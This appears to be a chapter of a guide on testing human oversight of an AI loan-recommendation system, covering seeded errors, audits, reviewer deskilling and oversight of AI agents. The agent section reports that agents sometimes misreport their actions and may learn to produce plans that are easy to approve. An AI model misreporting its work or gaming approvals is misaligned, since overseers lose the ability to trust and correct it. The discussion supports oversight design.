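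In a workshop study by Faas and colleagues, participants who had overseen an AI that graded student tests wanted a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities, a meaningful contribution to the work and contact with other overseers. A weekly meeting about difficult files could meet several of these needs. However, the participants had done only a short task, and the study didn't test whether meeting these needs would help them catch more errors.

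### Planting errors in the queue

A seeded case is a case with a known answer, placed among ordinary cases to test reviewers. To make one, the bank takes a past file that experts have already judged, changes the identifying details, attaches a wrong recommendation and adds it to an officer's queue. The software must prevent the officer's decision from creating a loan or marking anyone's credit record. Some seeded files should carry correct recommendations, or officers will learn to override the recommendation in any file that looks like a test.

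Suppose officers override 40 per cent of the seeded errors in the first month. The approximate 95 per cent margin around that catch rate is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the observed catch rate and n is the number of seeded errors.

| Seeded errors | Margin in percentage points | Range around 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10–70% |
| 50 | 14 | 26–54% |
| 200 | 7 | 33–47% |

If the bank requires a catch rate of 60 per cent, 50 seeded errors are enough to show that its officers fall short, but too few to track small changes. With 50 seeded errors a month, a fall from 40 to 30 per cent between two months could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points.

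Using more seeded errors gives a more precise figure but also makes errors more common in the files officers review. The bank handles about 10,000 real files a month, and the model is wrong in 8 per cent of them. Adding 200 errors would raise that share to almost 10 per cent. If the model were wrong in only one file in 200, even 50 seeded errors would double the number of errors officers see and might make them more alert than usual.

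The margin of error also accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If every seeded error involves a gap in income, the result doesn't show whether officers would notice a misread payslip.

Officers may learn to recognise the seeded errors, perhaps because the documents have old dates or the applicant has no telephone number. If they recognise one in three and always override it, and catch 40 per cent of the rest, the measured catch rate will be 60 per cent. The bank would then wrongly think its officers had met the standard. It can check for this by comparing the seeded results with an audit of real files.

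### Auditing acceptances as well as overrides

In a blind second review, another officer decides a real file without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision. A senior officer then settles the disagreements and checks a sample of the agreements, because two people can make the same mistake.

Suppose officers accept 9,400 recommendations in a month and override 600. The bank audits 400 of the acceptances and 200 of the overrides. It samples overrides at a higher rate because they are rarer.

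| | Files in the month | Files audited | Wrong decisions found | Estimated wrong decisions in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 600 | 200 | 93 | 279 |
| Acceptances | 9,400 | 400 | 20 | 470 |

The other 321 overrides corrected errors, so the estimated catch rate is 321 ÷ (321 + 470), or about 41 per cent. If the bank had audited only overrides, it would have found that nearly half were wrong and might have told officers to override less. It would have missed the larger problem, the 470 errors that officers accepted.

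The estimate is still rough, because 20 wrong decisions in 400 acceptances is compatible with anything from about 310 to 710 in the whole month, which would put the catch rate between 31 and 51 per cent. The second reviews also take 100 hours a month, at ten minutes per file. That is all the spare time the five reviewers have, since they can work 30 hours a day between them and the ordinary queue takes 25.

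### Fairness to staff and the effect of targets

If the bank shares 50 seeded errors among five officers, each sees ten. An officer who catches 40 per cent of errors on average has about a 5 per cent chance of catching one or none of the ten. Over a year, the bank would expect about three such results by chance, even if all five officers were equally good, so it would be unfair to discipline someone for one of them.

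Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that an employer may later use the data to judge performance. The bank should tell officers that it uses seeded cases, what it records, who sees the results and how long it keeps them. It doesn't have to say which files are tests. Reporting results for the whole team would serve the main purpose of finding out whether review works.

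They suggest that missed seeded errors could trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. A break is a reasonable response to fatigue, but the bank should not order one after every miss, because officers with a 40 per cent catch rate miss most seeded errors even when they aren't tired. A drop in the team's results late in the afternoon would be better evidence of fatigue.

Measures can also stop being useful when they become targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose officers override 6 per cent of recommendations and managers demand 10 per cent. Officers must then override another 40 recommendations in every 1,000. If they choose these at random from the ones they would have accepted, they will correct about two errors and create 38. A target for the catch rate alone has a similar flaw, since an officer can reach 100 per cent by overriding everything.

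Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for shorter review times with unchanged approval rates, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs can help the bank decide which files to audit, but they are a poor basis for judging an officer, who may simply have become faster.

### Whether overrides use information the AI lacks

Reviewers have good reason to depart from a recommendation when they know something the AI doesn't. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for evidence of such knowledge at Georgia State University, where an algorithm flagged students at risk and advisers decided how to help them. One student, for example, had a medical condition that made it hard to walk long distances, so the adviser planned a timetable with classrooms close together.

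Five specially trained advisers met with students who had entered in 2016 and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave. The researchers paired students with nearly identical administrative data, then repeatedly swapped the advisers' recorded actions within the pairs at random. If the advisers had used only those data and their help had made no difference, the real records should have predicted students' results no better than the swapped ones. The real records predicted results better for five kinds of help, which made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions, or 67 per cent.

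Schechtman and colleagues describe these interventions only as "potentially" expert. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers used extra information to target help. Help that benefited every student equally could also pass. So could advice on timetables, because students who already plan to return are more likely to ask for it. Three of the five kinds of help were associated with worse results, probably because advisers gave them to students in trouble. The advisers' notes mention money problems and personal circumstances, which supports the idea that advisers used extra information.

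The researchers also matched students on what the university knew about them at enrolment. An adviser who reacted to last term's grades could therefore pass the test, although an algorithm could have used those grades too. Because past risk scores were unavailable, the researchers couldn't tell when an adviser had disagreed with the algorithm. The 67 per cent figure describes interventions, so it doesn't show how many overrides use new information.

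A bank can study overrides more directly, because it has the recommendation and the officer's stated reason. Suppose it sorts the 200 audited overrides by reason:

| Officer's reason | Overrides | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document the model does not process | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| The same facts, weighed differently | 90 | 35 | 39% |
| No clear reason | 30 | 8 | 27% |

These officers are good at using hospital letters but poor at second-guessing the score. The bank should make such documents easier to find and ask for stronger reasons for overriding the score when officers have only the model's own data. Some officers may decide first and cite a letter afterwards, so the bank could give a sample of files to two other officers and show the letter to only one of them. If both reach the same decision, the letter probably didn't determine it.

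### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Officers who rely on recommendations for years may become worse at judging files without them. Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect measures this in a trial. The best-known evidence from daily work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the live video. Doctors' skill is often measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

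*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), used past records of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres to compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

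The study did not assign doctors or periods at random, so something besides the use of AI may have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Workload is another possible explanation. The doctors performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting the 734 with AI reported by Healthcare in Europe (2025). They found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the AI-assisted examinations, which is below the earlier rate without AI. This could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or that the doctors were busier.

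The Hospitalist reported that the researchers were surprised to find a larger decline in centres that started with higher detection rates. But some of those centres may have had an unusually good first three months, in which case their rates would have tended to fall anyway.

In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the study by Budzyń and colleagues. They argued that doctors may reallocate their skill, paying less attention to what the AI does well and more to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that the study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

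Later work has been more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

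| Detection rate (%) | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after using it than before. Six of the 13 doctors had lower rates at the end, five had higher rates and two had about the same.

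When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian clinics had removed it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian study could also have missed a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the raw figures are compatible with a fall of about five points or a rise of about three. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

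Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. An editorial on that work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2026), called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may have improved for other reasons over such a long period. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied only six endoscopists and reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that training with AI improved later performance.

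The evidence so far doesn't show that routine AI use generally erodes skill, and reading loan files is a very different task from searching a video. But a bank that never tests its officers without the model can't tell whether they could still work without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend practicing regularly with the AI off and auditing performance separately with and without it. Blind second reviews can serve both purposes, since the second officer judges each file without the model's recommendation.

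### When AI agents act faster than people can check

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages. A loan agent might collect an applicant's documents, write to an employer, update the bank's records and prepare an offer. If the agent takes one action every five seconds and an officer needs 20 seconds to judge each, checking every action by a single agent would keep four officers busy.

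For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents to write code. Before starting, the developers limited what the agents could do. They planned the work with the agents and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched an agent as it worked, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

In the interviews, they talked most about reviewing finished code, which was hard because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. After asking an agent to fix one mistake, they often felt they had to review everything again, in case it had changed something else. Many relied on four shortcuts:

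- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Each shortcut can miss errors. An agent may, for example, depart from its plan, and tests detect only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary adaptation when there is more output than anyone can read. Not everyone used them all the time. One developer, for instance, approved every line of code in serious projects.

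The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were experienced users. People with less technical knowledge may find agents harder to oversee.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who keep approving an agent's actions stop paying close attention and lose the skills they need to judge them. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals, the agent may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to approve. This loop is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility, and the colonoscopy studies give mixed support to the claim about skill. The two papers are not fully independent, because Passi worked on both.

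Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge the documents a search engine returns, whereas with an agent they must authorise actions in a plan already under way. They think better explanations would help but would not end reviewers' fatigue or give them expertise they lack.

Their proposals reduce the number of decisions a person has to make. The bank could let the agent read documents and draft an offer, but block it from sending the offer or changing a credit record without approval. Software could check that the figures match the application. The officer would then review the whole draft at once, with every change marked. Auditors should compare the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did.

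### When to retrain staff, change the system or suspend it

Before the bank sees any results, it should decide which ones will require action and name the person who must act. The right response depends on what caused the result.

| What the bank finds | First response |
|---|---|
| The team's catch rate is clearly below 60 per cent and the model's error rate is steady | Check the time per file, then retrain officers on the errors they missed |
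| Most officers miss the same kind of error | Add the missing evidence to the screen or have the developer correct the model |
| The model's error rate rises for one kind of application | Withhold recommendations on those files until the developer has fixed and retested the model |
| Overrides do not take effect, or officers with the model make more errors than officers without it | Suspend the model |
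| One error causes serious harm and the bank cannot tell who else is at risk | Suspend the model at once and investigate |

Chance alone will set off some of these triggers. If the bank checks one measure every month at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. After one bad month it can take simple steps, such as checking workloads, and quickly audit more files before it does anything expensive. It should not wait for statistical certainty when people may be suffering serious harm.

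Suspending the model also requires extra staff. If officers need eight minutes to decide a file without it, a day's 500 files take 67 hours of work and require 12 officers. The five on duty could decide only 225. A bank with no plan for the other 275 will be under pressure to keep a faulty model running. To prepare, the bank could arrange to borrow trained staff from other branches, and plan to handle urgent applications first and tell the other applicants how long they will wait. Before switching the model back on, the bank should repeat the test that the model or the officers failed.

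### When effective case review is impossible

Reviewers sometimes can't catch enough errors even after the bank has given them time, training and better information. They may have no information that the model lacks, or the system may have to act within seconds. Keeping them would then cost money and give applicants false reassurance.

The bank could let the model decide alone where staff can easily reverse its mistakes and tests show it is accurate enough. The bank would have to meet the legal conditions for solely automated decisions, and could move its reviewers to audits and appeals. The 25 hours a day they spent on 500 files would cover 50 half-hour appeals. The decorator could then send in the hospital letter and have someone read it properly. But appeals help only people who know they can contest a decision and feel confident enough to do so, so the bank would still need to audit uncontested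 refusals.

The bank can limit how many actions AI agents take, or delay each action long enough for someone to cancel it. Neither measure is enough if an action could cause serious harm that nobody can undo. If people can't review such actions effectively and the AI isn't safe enough to take them alone, the organisation should not use it for that work.
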